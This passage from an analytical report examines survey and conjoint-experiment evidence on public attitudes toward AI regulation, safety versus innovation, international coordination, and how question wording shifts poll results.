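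An official who judges the public by colleagues and friends might therefore underrate the demand for safety and overrate the appeal of government. But Lundgren and Tallberg had not planned this comparison in advance, and some of the gap may reflect differences between countries. High earners made up 48% of the Indian sample and 35% of the Chinese one, but only 13% of the German and American ones. Respondents in India and China cared least about safety, and those in China had the strongest preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg do not mention adjusting for country here.

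People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable, or who expected it to affect them badly, had a stronger preference for safety. Left-right ideology made little difference to any of the three choices. The preference for government rules was stronger among people with more confidence in their government and weaker among those with more confidence in technology companies.

Across the seven countries, people who trusted government more also tended to trust technology companies more, with a correlation of 0.44 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). People who saw AI as risky tended to trust both less, with correlations of −0.26 for government and −0.37 for companies. Pew found a similar link between concern about AI and trust in one's own government in 19 countries. A question that forces people to choose between government and companies cannot show whether they distrust both.

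### Why 61% of choices is not 61% of people

The main result, 61%, is the share of choices that favored safety, not the share of people who put safety first. Very different populations could produce it. For example, 61% of people might always choose safety and 39% always choose innovation, or 22% might always choose safety while the other 78% choose at random with even odds.

The average preference can even be the opposite of the majority's. *Discussion* (Imai, 2020), a set of conference slides, describes a dispute about this among political scientists. Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik devised an example with five voters, three of whom preferred a male candidate to a female one of the same party. The standard conjoint estimate nevertheless showed a preference for women, because those three cared more about party, while the other two cared a great deal about gender.

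The same rankings can be applied to AI rules. Suppose that five people rank four proposals like this:

| Rank | Three of the people | The other two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innovation, government | Safety, firms |
| 2 | Safety, government | Safety, government |
| 3 | Innovation, firms | Innovation, firms |
| 4 | Safety, firms | Innovation, government |

There are four ways to pair a safety proposal with an innovation proposal. The three people on the left each choose safety in only one pair, where the government writes the safety rules and firms write the innovation rules. The two people on the right choose safety in all four. Safety therefore wins 3 + 8 = 11 of the 20 choices, or 55%, even though three of the five people prefer innovation to safety whenever the rule-maker is the same.

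Bansak, Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto defended the standard estimate, which for a feature with two versions is the difference between the marginal means. Imai explains that they interpret it as how much a candidate's vote share would change, on average, with one version of the feature instead of the other. In elections, strong preferences on one point outweigh weak ones on another, so an estimate that combines direction and strength can be what a researcher needs. Imai concludes that the two sides agree about what the number means and disagree only about whether it is useful.

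The 12-point gap can help a legislator judge whether a bill would gain support if it were aimed at safety. It can't support a campaigner's claim that most people put safety before innovation, because it doesn't measure how many people do.

Lundgren and Tallberg also could not easily have counted them. The average respondent saw only about five tasks in which safety was at stake. Someone who answered five such tasks at random would have about a 19% chance of choosing safety at least four times and looking like a firm supporter. A direct question about safety and innovation would be a better way to count people, but it would not show how much else they would give up for either.

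### Innovation is not speed

Neither option in the experiment mentioned time, so a choice of safety does not show how much delay people would accept. The preference for a careful approach in the Fox News and Harris polls does not show this either. A regulation that strengthens innovation would not necessarily make frontier AI arrive sooner, since it could, for example, subsidise small firms that build medical software.

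The experiment also dealt with the use of AI in offices, police forces and armies. Its introductions described call centres, facial recognition and attack drones rather than the training of new models.

Innovation was also a vague benefit. "People's safety" sounds more personal than "technological innovation". The introductions included examples of both benefits and risks, but no proposal included an estimate of how many jobs or treatments people would give up under the safer rule.

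*Public Preferences for Governing AI Technology* (Ehret, 2022), an earlier conjoint experiment with more specific stakes, asked 932 people in Germany, the United Kingdom, Chile, India and China which of two algorithms the authorities should prohibit. Each person made five such choices between algorithms that varied at random in seven ways, including whether they put people like the respondent out of work, created new jobs, took personal data without consent or discriminated. The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to the chance that respondents would ban an algorithm, compared with a harmless version or, for job creation, one that created no jobs.

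| Feature of the algorithm | Germany | UK | Chile | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk of unemployment | +15 | +11 | +11 | +7 | +7 |
| Creates new jobs | −13 | −14 | −9 | −13 | −7* |
| Takes data without consent | +22 | +14 | −3* | +9* | +8 |
| Discriminates | +17 | +10 | +9 | +4* | +2* |

An asterisk again marks effects that are not significant at the 5% level. The Indian figure for unemployment is for a "somewhat high" risk.

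People in all five countries wanted protection from unemployment and were more lenient towards algorithms that created jobs. The countries differed more on privacy and discrimination, which mattered most in Germany and Britain. Lundgren and Tallberg later found the strongest preference for safety in those same two countries. The preference for safety may be weak in China and India because people there care about some harms, such as losing a job, but associate innovation with work and regard other harms as less serious.

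The comparison is rough because Ehret collected the data in 2019, before ChatGPT's release, from fewer than 200 people per country on average. The Indian sample was also mostly urban, educated and male. With samples this small, an effect may be real even if it was not statistically significant.

Ehret's respondents also had to ban one algorithm in every pair, so the results show which systems they would ban first but not whether they wanted any ban. Banning a harmful algorithm is different from slowing the whole field, and none of the seven features concerned the pace of development or who would enforce the ban.

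### Government against firms is not few against many

When Lundgren and Tallberg asked about government and firms, they asked who would develop the regulation, not who would own AI, operate it or set its pace.

It also doesn't specify how many companies or agencies would be in charge. "Technology firms" could mean three very large companies or three hundred in a standards body, and "government authorities" could mean one ministry with the power to halt any training run or a dozen agencies that check each other. A respondent who fears concentrated control could reasonably choose either answer.

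The small gap between government and firms is therefore weak evidence that people don't care who is in charge. In any conjoint experiment, how much a feature affects people's choices depends on which versions of it the researchers offer. If one proposal had named a new agency that could shut down a laboratory, and the other had left that decision to the laboratory's managers, people's choices might have depended far more on who made the rules. A direct test would have to vary the length of a delay and the number of bodies in control.

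The international option is closer to dispersed control, because the introduction described it as rules agreed by many countries. But people who like that idea might not accept the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which the United States and China would run at first. Those are also the two countries in the experiment where people did not prefer international rules. Americans were evenly divided, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, most clearly for AI in warfare.

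## When slowing down means giving up control

A country may lose its lead in AI if it slows down alone, or some control over its own decisions if it slows down together with its rivals. The proposals that Lundgren and Tallberg showed their respondents mentioned neither risk. A few American pollsters have asked about one or the other, but almost never both.

### Fathom's questions about control

Fathom surveyed 2,036 Americans online between January 29 and February 4, 2026. According to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026), people first rated twenty principles for a good future with AI, then judged those principles with trade-offs attached, and finally chose between competing positions.

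Some of the questions were about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The table combines the results that Fathom and Axios report.

| Question, in paraphrase | Result |
|---|---|
| Slow the development of AGI until its risks are better understood | 83% support |
| Coordinate with other countries to manage this | 47% support |
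| Coordinate, with the United States giving up some control over its own AI decisions | 34% support |
| International coordination on AGI, or full US control of the country's AI | 49% coordination, 41% US control |

Most of the drop in support comes before the question mentions a loss of control. Support falls by 36 points when the question brings in other countries, and by another 13 when it adds that the United States would give something up. So at least 36% of respondents wanted to slow AGI but did not support doing it through international coordination. Some may want the United States to slow down alone, and some may expect other governments to cheat. Others may never have thought about how a slowdown would work, since the goal that 83% endorsed did not specify an enforcer, a time limit or any downsides.

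The phrase "some control" is also vague. It could mean letting foreign inspectors visit a few data centres, or letting a council that includes China veto American training runs. Someone who would accept the inspectors but not the veto could give only one answer.

Fathom concludes that people want AI they can trust, but not at the cost of American leadership. That goes further than the 34% figure supports, because a country can lose control without losing leadership. If a treaty stopped every country where it stood, the United States could lose control over its pace and keep whatever lead it had, and without a treaty it could still fall behind while keeping full control.

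### How 34% and 49% can both be right

Opponents of an AI treaty could cite the finding that only 34% supported ceding some control, while supporters could cite the finding that 49% chose coordination and 41% chose full US control. The two results are compatible because people were comparing coordination with different things.

A nurse might dislike the idea of foreign officials having a say over American AI but think an uncontrolled race would be worse. She would say no if a pollster asked whether she supports giving up control, but she would pick international coordination if the only other option were the United States going its own way.

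If the same respondents answered both of Fathom's questions, a fair number of people resemble the nurse. At least 15% (49 − 34) chose coordination over full US control but did not support it if it meant giving up some American control. More broadly, 66% did not support giving up control and only 41% chose full US control, so at least 25% backed neither, including people who were unsure.

The wording may also explain part of the difference. One option in the forced choice refers to "full" US control, which implies but doesn't state that coordination would reduce that control. Some people may have assumed that the United States would still get its way most of the time.

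A US Senate vote on a treaty would resemble the forced choice, because senators would have to accept the treaty or leave the country with full control. But opponents would spend the months before the vote telling people exactly what the country would give up, and Fathom found only 34% support when people were told this.

According to Fathom, Republicans are the only group that prefers national control to international coordination on AGI. But when Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, asked about cooperation on AI, only 19% of Republicans preferred working independently to working with a small or large group of allies. Cooperating with allies to develop AI is easier to support, though, than making a deal with rivals to delay it. America would still risk losing its lead in a slowdown that left out China.

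General attitudes to sovereignty also seem to matter. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who favour solving global problems together, even when this reduces national sovereignty, have a stronger preference for international AI rules. Some of the opposition to ceding control over AI may therefore have little to do with AI. Some people see no conflict between national dominance and partnership. RAND's respondents rated American dominance in AI as very important but still leaned towards partnerships, including multinational ones, to run it.

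### When the stated price is speed

Support for AI oversight changes little when the question mentions slower progress. In Fathom's survey, 86% said it was important to verify that AI meets standards "even if it slows innovation", and 87% said it was important to hold companies accountable even if this created liability risks for them. In a Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI development, and 9% opposed it.

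But many of these people want AI to slow down. Quinnipiac also asked what American AI companies should do, and 47% said they should slow down, while 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. At least 63% of all respondents, or nearly three-quarters of those who supported the safety standards, must also have wanted companies to slow down or stop. These people probably saw "even if it slows down AI development" as describing a benefit.

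A question about a tradeoff tests people's views only if they mind what they would give up. For most people, losing American control of AI is a better test than losing speed, and Fathom's respondents were much less willing to accept it.

Support for slowing down can also weaken when the alternative is another safety measure. Child safety was the top priority for Fathom's respondents, with 90% rating it very important. Despite this agreement on the goal, Fathom reports that the public is split between requiring companies to verify that a product is safe for children before launch and allowing faster release with continuous monitoring.

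### When the stated price is the lead over China

Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often argue that such rules would hand the lead to China. Pollsters have turned this argument into survey questions.

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 2,702 registered voters on April 3–7, 2026 (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). A majority preferred stricter AI regulation even if it might mean ceding the lead to China. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats or independents, but more Republicans favoured stricter regulation than opposed it.

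In March 2025 the same firm had asked 2,299 voters about stricter rules that would make American companies less competitive globally, and majorities in every party supported them. Republican support may have weakened over the following year, or Republicans may object more to losing to China than to becoming less competitive.

The March 2025 survey also found that majorities supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's AI development. Swartz concludes that voters care about both safety and staying ahead of China, and that most choose safety when they have to choose.

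Other pollsters found less decisive results. Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 1,000 registered voters on March 9–10 which risk was bigger. Of these, 43% worried more about limited regulation, 33% worried more about strict rules that might let a country like China lead, and 23% were not sure. Among those who chose a side, the split was 57% to 43%.

Napolitan's question compares two dangers rather than two policies. Someone who thinks unregulated AI is the greater danger might still oppose strict rules, perhaps because they expect officials to write bad ones.

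In an older, undated poll, America's New Majority Project, a political advocacy group, asked the same people about limits on AI before and after raising the threat of China leading in AI. Support for policies that limit rapid development fell from 66% to 50%, while support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%. Limits still had more support than speed.

The questions differ in what they tell people about the cost:

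| Poll | Cost of the cautious option, as put to respondents | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | None stated directly; the rapid option would keep the country ahead of rivals like China | 8 in 10 for a careful approach |
| Change Research, March 2025 | American companies become less competitive | Majority for stricter rules |
| Change Research, April 2026 | The lead may pass to China | Majority for stricter rules |
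| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Countries like China might become the world leader | 43% see light regulation as the bigger risk, 33% strict regulation |
| America's New Majority Project, undated | China might become the world leader | 50% for limits, 33% for speed |

The questions about Chinese leadership present it only as something that might result from strict rules, so respondents had to judge for themselves how likely it was. Strict rules are much easier to accept for a voter who takes "might" to mean one chance in twenty than for one who thinks China would certainly take over. Respondents also had to imagine what Chinese leadership would involve, which could be anything from more popular chatbots to better weapons.

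How much a delay would weaken America's position also depends on how long it lasts. A month of extra testing might not weaken it at all, but a ten-year ban that China ignored would almost certainly end America's lead.

### A lead that few Americans think they have

Warnings about ceding the lead in AI assume that the United States has it, but few Americans think it does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults on June 22–28. In the survey, 12% thought the United States was more advanced than China in developing AI, 36% thought China was more advanced, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Even among Republicans, more put China ahead (30%) than the United States (17%).

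People who believe China is already winning don't think strict rules would give away an American lead, although the rules could make it harder to win back. The same belief could also make them more eager to speed up. So the Change Research majority includes people who had quite different choices in mind when they answered the same question, and the share who would knowingly trade an American lead for stricter rules could be smaller than that majority.

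Americans are also lukewarm about leading the world in AI. In Pew Research Center's survey, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, 34% said somewhat important, and 22% said not too or not at all important. Ortutay and Sanders report that in AP-NORC's September poll, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer said so of competing with China.

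These ratings are not trade-offs either, because a respondent could call everything extremely important. But they do show who would mind losing the lead most:

| Group | Extremely or very important for the US to lead | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43% | 22% |
| Ages 18–29 | 26% | 36% |
| Ages 65 and over | 56% | 11% |
| Republicans | 54% | 14% |
| Democrats | 34% | 29% |

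Republicans and Democrats agree on keeping AI under human control but disagree about international competition, as AP-NORC also found. A slowdown that both parties welcome in the abstract could therefore become a partisan issue once its opponents bring up China.

Young adults care least about the US leading in AI. America's New Majority Project found that only 23% of Generation Z thought Chinese leadership in AI was a greater risk than rapid development at home, compared with 43% of all respondents. But in Fathom's survey, the heaviest users of AI, who tend to be younger, male and slightly more Republican, were the most willing to give up oversight for faster development. Young people who are enthusiastic about AI therefore seem to want different things from young people in general.

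In a July 2024 poll by the AI Policy Institute, cited by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026), three out of four voters were already sceptical of the argument that the United States should race China on AI.

A joint slowdown would keep the United States from losing its lead only if China complied. America's New Majority Project found that 74% of respondents did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. People who hold that view might expect the United States to lose both its control and its lead under a treaty, unless inspectors could catch a violation in time.

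### Why two majorities do not make a joint preference

Combining Fathom's results does not show that the public wants a slowdown even under international control, because the percentages are consistent with a wide range of values for the share of people who hold both views.

If 83 out of 100 people want to slow AGI and 34 accept that the United States would give up some control, then between 17 and 34 people hold both views. The overlap is smallest if all 17 people who do not want a slowdown accept a loss of control, which leaves 17 others who hold both views. It is largest if everyone who accepts a loss of control also wants a slowdown. The table shows both extremes.

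| Of 100 people | Smallest overlap | Largest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Want a slowdown and accept giving up control | 17 | 34 |
| Want a slowdown but do not accept giving up control | 66 | 49 |
| Accept giving up control but do not want a slowdown | 17 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 17 |

In general, if a share *p* of people hold one view and a share *q* hold another, the share who hold both lies between

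max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) and min(*p*, *q*).

Statisticians call these the Fréchet bounds. For three views with shares *p*, *q* and *r*, the lower bound is *p* + *q* + *r* − 2, or zero if that is negative, so each extra view makes it harder to guarantee any overlap.

Two separate majorities guarantee that a majority holds both views only if the percentages add up to more than 150. Only one of these pairs passes:

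| One view | Another view in the same poll | Share holding both |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AGI (Fathom, 83%) | Coordinate internationally (47%) | 30% to 47% |
| Slow AGI (Fathom, 83%) | Coordinate and give up some US control (34%) | 17% to 34% |
| Limit rapid AI development (America's New Majority Project, 66%) | Do not trust China's Communist Party to keep an agreement (74%) | 40% to 66% |
| Companies should slow down or stop (Quinnipiac, 77%) | Little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies (74%) | 51% to 74% |

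Quinnipiac's results show that, allowing for sampling error, at least about half of Americans both want AI companies to slow down and distrust the people who run them. Fathom's results cannot show majority support for slowing AGI if that means giving up American control, because at most 34% could hold that view.

The overlap between the two views in Fathom's survey is probably closer to 34% than to 17%. It would be about 28% (0.83 × 0.34) if the views were unrelated. But it would be odd for people to support giving up control to manage a slowdown they didn't want, so most of those who accepted the loss of control presumably wanted the slowdown, though a few may have agreed with everything.

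The bounds also imply that between 49% and 66% of all respondents wanted AGI slowed but did not support giving up control for it. That is 59% to 80% of those who wanted a slowdown, a majority even at the lower bound.

Fathom could replace the range with an exact figure by counting how many respondents gave both answers. Even then, it would be uncertain how a referendum would turn out between slower AGI with some loss of American control and the present pace with full control. People who want a slowdown and accept the loss would vote for the slower option. People who don't want a slowdown would presumably vote against it, since accepting a loss of control isn't the same as wanting one. People who want a slowdown but don't accept the loss would have to decide whether pace or control matters more.

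With the smallest overlap, the slower option could get from 17% of the vote, if all 66 torn voters put control first, to 83%, if they all put pace first. With the largest overlap, it could get from 34% to 83%, and would need about a third of the 49 torn voters for a majority. Fathom's totals are compatible with a landslide for either option, because they show how many people hold each view but not how strongly they hold it.

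### The question that nobody seems to have asked

No pollster appears to have asked people to choose between slower AI under one strong authority and faster AI under many controllers, but several have asked about parts of that choice.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that people in Bryson Gillette's survey rated slow, heavily regulated development and, in a separate question, chose who should determine how companies develop expert-level and superhuman AI. The top three choices were international scientific organisations, national regulatory agencies and independent scientific organisations, followed by AI companies. Because the questions were separate, nobody had to accept a decision-maker they liked less to get slower development.

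The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that people preferred oversight like that of pharmaceuticals to self-regulation by the industry. In the United States, one federal agency decides whether a new medicine may be sold. People who favor this kind of oversight may be thinking of careful testing rather than control by a single agency.

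Fathom comes closer to asking about concentration of control. Its respondents preferred shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%. But the question didn't mention the pace of development or specify how many bodies would share decisions. Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment also left out both.

A conjoint experiment could put the parts together. Respondents would choose between two plans for frontier AI, with features such as these:

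| Feature | Possible versions |
|---|---|
| Pace: delay before anyone may train a stronger model | None, six months, two years, ten years |
| Number of controllers who set the pace | One, five, fifty |
| Type of controller | Technology companies, government agencies, panels of independent scientists |
| Voters' power to remove the controllers | Yes, at the next election; no |
| Risk of a catastrophe if nobody slows down | 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100, 1 in 10 |

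Both plans in a pair would have the same level of risk, but that level would vary between pairs, so researchers could find out whether people accept more concentrated control as the risk grows. If the plans within a pair differed in risk, most people would probably just pick the safer one.

The introduction would also have to specify the danger. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 52% of adults were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting on their own to do so. A single strong authority might stop a runaway AI agent, but someone who fears what people will do with AI has good reason to worry about that authority too.

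Researchers would also need to explain how several controllers would make decisions. If each of fifty companies could decide for itself, respondents might reasonably assume that a ten-year delay would collapse within weeks, and their answers would then reflect their views on enforcement rather than on concentration of control. One solution is to have the controllers decide by majority vote and to tell respondents that any delay will hold. Elections to remove a company's managers would be unusual but possible if the public owned enough voting stock. The introduction should also name something that people lose by waiting, such as new medical treatments.

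The first four features allow 72 different plans (4 × 3 × 3 × 2). If the software drew pairs at random, the two plans would differ in pace three-quarters of the time and in the number of controllers two-thirds of the time. In half of the pairs that differed in both, the slower plan would have fewer controllers. About a quarter of all pairs would therefore make respondents choose between slower AI and dispersed control. If 2,000 respondents each compared eight pairs, they would face this choice about 4,000 times in total.

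The starkest choice, between a ten-year delay with one controller and no delay with fifty controllers, would come up only about 220 times, which gives a margin of error of nearly 7 points even under ideal conditions. So researchers should also show everyone one fixed pair before the random ones, with "not sure" as an option. In a simple random sample of 2,000, the margin would be about 2 points, and the result would be a percentage of people instead of a percentage of choices.

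Suppose, for illustration, that a plan loses 10 points when it has one controller instead of fifty, and gains 6 points from a two-year delay. On average, people would reject a two-year slowdown if it required a single authority. But if the loss shrank from 10 points to 2 when voters could remove that authority, people would mainly be objecting to power they cannot take back. A campaigner for a slowdown would then do better to offer elections than a shorter delay. If the loss shrank only when the risk was 1 in 10, people would be treating concentrated control as an emergency measure.

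Estimating how the effect of one feature depends on another requires a large sample. In the simplest case, with two versions of each feature, researchers need about four times as many choices to measure this dependence as precisely as the average effect of a single feature. A survey of 2,000 people might be large enough to show whether Americans prefer many controllers to one, but too small to show whether elections or a greater danger would change that preference.

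Fifty rival treaty organisations would make little sense, so an international version could instead vary whether the United States can overrule the treaty body and whether China has to observe the same delay. Respondents would then have to weigh a slowdown that gives up some American control against one that risks the American lead.

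## How far the wording of a question moves the answer

Support for international coordination on AGI fell in Fathom's survey when the question mentioned a loss of American control, but coordination with and without that loss are arguably two different policies. Pollsters can also move an answer without changing the policy, for instance by giving a reason for one side or changing the alternative offered. Split-sample experiments measure this effect most reliably.

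### Reasons and agreement

Some of the clearest measurements of wording effects come from polls on subjects other than AI. In 2023 YouGov randomly divided British respondents into three groups and asked them about leaving the European Convention on Human Rights. One group read a statement giving border control as a reason to leave, another read one giving legal protection of rights as a reason to stay, and the third was asked to choose without reading either statement.

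| Question | Leave | Stay | Took neither side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to control the borders better | 38% | 41% | 21% |
| Plain choice between leaving and staying | 20% | 48% | 32% |
| Agree or disagree: stay, to protect human rights | 21% | 61% | 18% |

The border-control statement nearly doubled support for leaving. The human-rights statement raised support for staying by 13 points without reducing support for leaving, so the extra support seems to have come from people who would otherwise have been undecided.

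YouGov attributes these shifts to the reasons given in the questions. But both slanted questions also used the agree/disagree format and the plain one did not, so people's tendency to agree with statements may have contributed. In a second YouGov experiment, 22% of Britons said yes when asked whether they agreed that the government was not doing enough to help Ukraine, and 24% agreed when the question said "agree or disagree". When they could choose between too little, too much and about the right amount, 17% said "too little". The format therefore added five to seven points, or perhaps less, since "about the right amount" is an easy answer for people with only a mild complaint. If the format had a similar effect on the Convention question, the border-control reason accounts for 11 to 13 of the 18 points.

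Britons had firmer views on Ukraine than on the Convention, where roughly a quarter usually say they don't know. Questions about who should control AI are probably more like the Convention question, because about a third of people are usually unsure about them.

The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, including three agree/disagree items. In one, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6% disagreed. Subtracting seven points for acquiescence would still leave 79%. A bigger problem is that the item mentions no drawback, and few people would reject a safety device that has none. In another, 84% agreed with a statement that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. This item combines two claims, so a voter who doubts the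 risk but sees no harm in Congress looking into it cannot answer them separately.

People do not agree with every statement they are shown. In *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) showed American voters quotations about AI without naming the speakers. Only 32% agreed with the investor Marc Andreessen that AI may be the best thing civilisation has created, while 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV that its builders must cultivate moral discernment.

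### Changing the alternative

In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. In two other questions, respondents had to choose between a similar policy and an alternative. The policy was a temporary ban on building anything more powerful than today's AI until research proves it safe. Respondents' support for the ban depended almost entirely on which alternative they were offered.

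| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI | No regulation | 63% | 17% |
| More powerful AI | Mandatory safeguards | 21% | 66% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% |
| Local data centres | Data centres with AI safeguards | 38% | 47% |

Support for a ban on local data centres fell 19 points when the alternative included safeguards, and the ban went from clearly winning to losing. The drop was almost the same among Democrats (from 63% to 44%) and Republicans (from 49% to 29%). A campaigner for a ban could accurately cite 63% from the poll, and an opponent 21%.

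Pollsters can get around this problem by asking voters to choose between each pair of options. Mandatory safeguards beat the ban, and they beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Voting theorists call an option that beats each rival a Condorcet winner, and a pollster can't easily produce one by leaving out an inconvenient alternative. If voters' preferences were consistent, at most 21% ranked the ban first and at most 8% ranked no regulation first.

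Still, the wording favours the safeguards. They would include "preventing AI from being used to create bioweapons and from evading human control", so voters could have the safety a ban is meant to provide without the delay. Someone who thinks companies do not know how to build such safeguards might prefer the ban. The safeguards for data centres also included job protections such as retraining, which may have won over people who care little about AI safety.

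### How balanced the AI Policy Institute's poll is

Researchers at the AI Policy Institute tried eight framings and report that voters favoured oversight in all of them, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. The institute advocates regulation, which is a reason to read its questions closely. The table also shows what voters read about the arguments.

| Oversight option | Alternative | For oversight | Against | Arguments shown |
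|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safeguards | No regulation | 78% | 8% | Dangers of AI, but no cost of regulation |
| A law requiring companies to test models | Oppose it | 71% | 13% | Both sides |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on opportunity | 69% | 19% | Both sides, with four dangers listed in the safety option |
| Formal review, like that of new drugs | Light-touch oversight | 68% | 20% | Both sides |
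| Required review | Voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| Formal safety review | Oppose it | 65% | 19% | Both sides |
| Government-led standards | Company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Both sides |
| Testing by government experts | Oppose it | 59% | 23% | Both sides |

The institute says most of its policy questions pair each option with the strongest objection to it. That description is accurate for most of them, but the question with the most lopsided result, 78%, includes no objection to regulation, and its alternative is a position hardly anyone holds. The question on required versus voluntary review is more neutral because it gives no reasons for either option. Its 65% is a better estimate of support for mandatory oversight than the 78%.

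The eight questions also describe different policies, so the 19-point range does not come from wording alone. The two questions about formal review come closest to asking about the same policy in different words, and their results, 65% and 68%, are too close to distinguish.

Support was 12 points higher for the proposal to have companies conduct the tests than for the one to have government experts do it. In both, voters read that critics feared slower progress and too much government power. Among Democrats, 72% supported company testing and 56% supported government testing, while the difference among Republicans was smaller, at 72% and 65%. Democrats' distrust of the Trump administration would explain that pattern better than the wording would.

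The institute also says it tested several framings with split samples. Its published results give the number of respondents for questions that only some people answered, but not for these eight. If everyone answered all eight, earlier questions may have influenced later answers, since the survey repeatedly mentioned bioweapons and cyberattacks.

### A more neutral question about a pause

After the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, YouGov asked Americans about the proposal using three versions of a question. Between 58% and 61% supported it, and 19% to 23% opposed it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, suspected that some of that support was a demand effect, in which respondents guess what answer a pollster wants and give it. For example, one version mentioned more than 1,000 signatories, which makes supporting the pause sound like the respectable opinion.

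Rethink Priorities told 2,444 adults only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and also gave the view of others who disagreed. In that poll, 51% were supportive, 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure.

The more neutral wording may explain the drop of seven to ten points, but this was not a split-sample experiment, and Rethink Priorities recruited from a different online panel. One of YouGov's versions also included a short statement of opposition, and 60% still supported the pause.

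Another result from the same survey shows how much two polls can differ when their wording is almost the same. In January 2023, Monmouth University found that 55% favoured and 41% opposed a federal agency regulating AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. In April, Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question and found 70% in favour and 21% opposed. Three months of news about ChatGPT could have changed some minds, or the two samples may have contained different sorts of people. Either could also have produced the gap on the pause.

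Rethink Priorities also added time limits to a question about extinction. YouGov, which gave no time limit, had found that 44% thought AI very or somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 9% thought it at least moderately likely within ten years, and 22% within fifty. The answer scales differ, but the time limit matters when people use such figures to justify a slowdown now, because a danger two centuries away is a weak reason for one.

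### What people picture when they read "AI"

The same two pollsters' results differed even more on whether AI would do more good or more harm. Monmouth found that 9% expected more good and 41% more harm, while Rethink Priorities found 48% and 31%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have made respondents think of hostile robots. It also offered fewer answer options, which may have led many people with a mild leaning to choose equal good and harm. That answer was chosen by 46% of respondents in Monmouth's poll and 19% in Rethink Priorities' later one.

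For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the newsletter Second Raven surveyed 500 American adults in October 2025. They responded to a statement that Ipsos had used earlier: "Products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks." An AI interviewer then asked them what they had been thinking about when they answered.

| What respondents had considered | Agreed | Disagreed |
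|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals (about 64%) | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society (36%) | 31% | 39% |
| Everyone | 50% | 20% |

People who thought about their own use of AI mentioned finding information and saving time, while those who thought about society mentioned lost jobs, surveillance and gains going mostly to large companies.

The interviews cannot establish Second Raven's conclusion that people's answers depended entirely on what they had in mind. People who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up society, and since the interviews came after the answers, some may have been finding reasons for a choice they had already made. If the conclusion is right, and anyone who starts thinking about society answers like those who already do, 87% of people would have to think about society, instead of 36%, for the public to be evenly split. Ipsos had found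 an almost even split on the same statement, 42% to 41%, which suggests that the two surveys also differed in their samples or answer options.

Giving people a definition of AI can also change their answers. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people answered nine questions about what AI is, read one of five definitions at random, and answered the questions again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed, and people generally did better on the questions. However, the survey had no comparison group that answered twice without reading a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

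The FrameWorks Institute, which advises advocates on how to communicate, recommends definitions that say AI has no consciousness, partly because they calm people's fear of AI taking over. In its interviews and focus groups, people who read such a definition worried less about machines subjugating humanity. A pollster who opened with one might therefore find less support for slowing AI, although the institute did not test this. Such a definition is also not neutral, because it may reassure readers for a bad reason, since a system without consciousness can still be dangerous.

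The label may affect answers less than the description. Dreksler and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which researchers asked Americans which applications used the technology. The answers were much the same whether the researchers wrote "AI", "robots" or both. Most people had not yet used a chatbot, so the public may now see more difference between the two words.

### A choice between workers and profits

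In Blue Rose Research's March 2026 slide deck, *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*, 58% of 6,594 respondents wanted the government to give priority to helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limited technology companies' profits. 20% preferred incentives for companies to keep innovating so that America outcompeted the world, even if that let those companies profit while eliminating American jobs. The other 22% were not sure.

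*Polling as Propaganda*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), calls this a false choice. ITIF is a think tank that wants faster productivity growth and accepts that some jobs will disappear as a result. The paper says Blue Rose assumed a conflict between workers and companies and aimed to find messages that help Democrats. Blue Rose's deck supports the second point, since its last chart ranks videos by how much they raise support for the party.

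ITIF is also right about the question. Each option combines a policy, a goal and a sacrifice, and the sacrifices are not equally painful, because one is company profits and the other is people's jobs. A voter who wants to use general taxation to help displaced workers, while also encouraging innovation, has no option that fits. The 58% shows that many people put jobs before technology profits, but it doesn't show how much growth they would give up or whether they want AI slowed.

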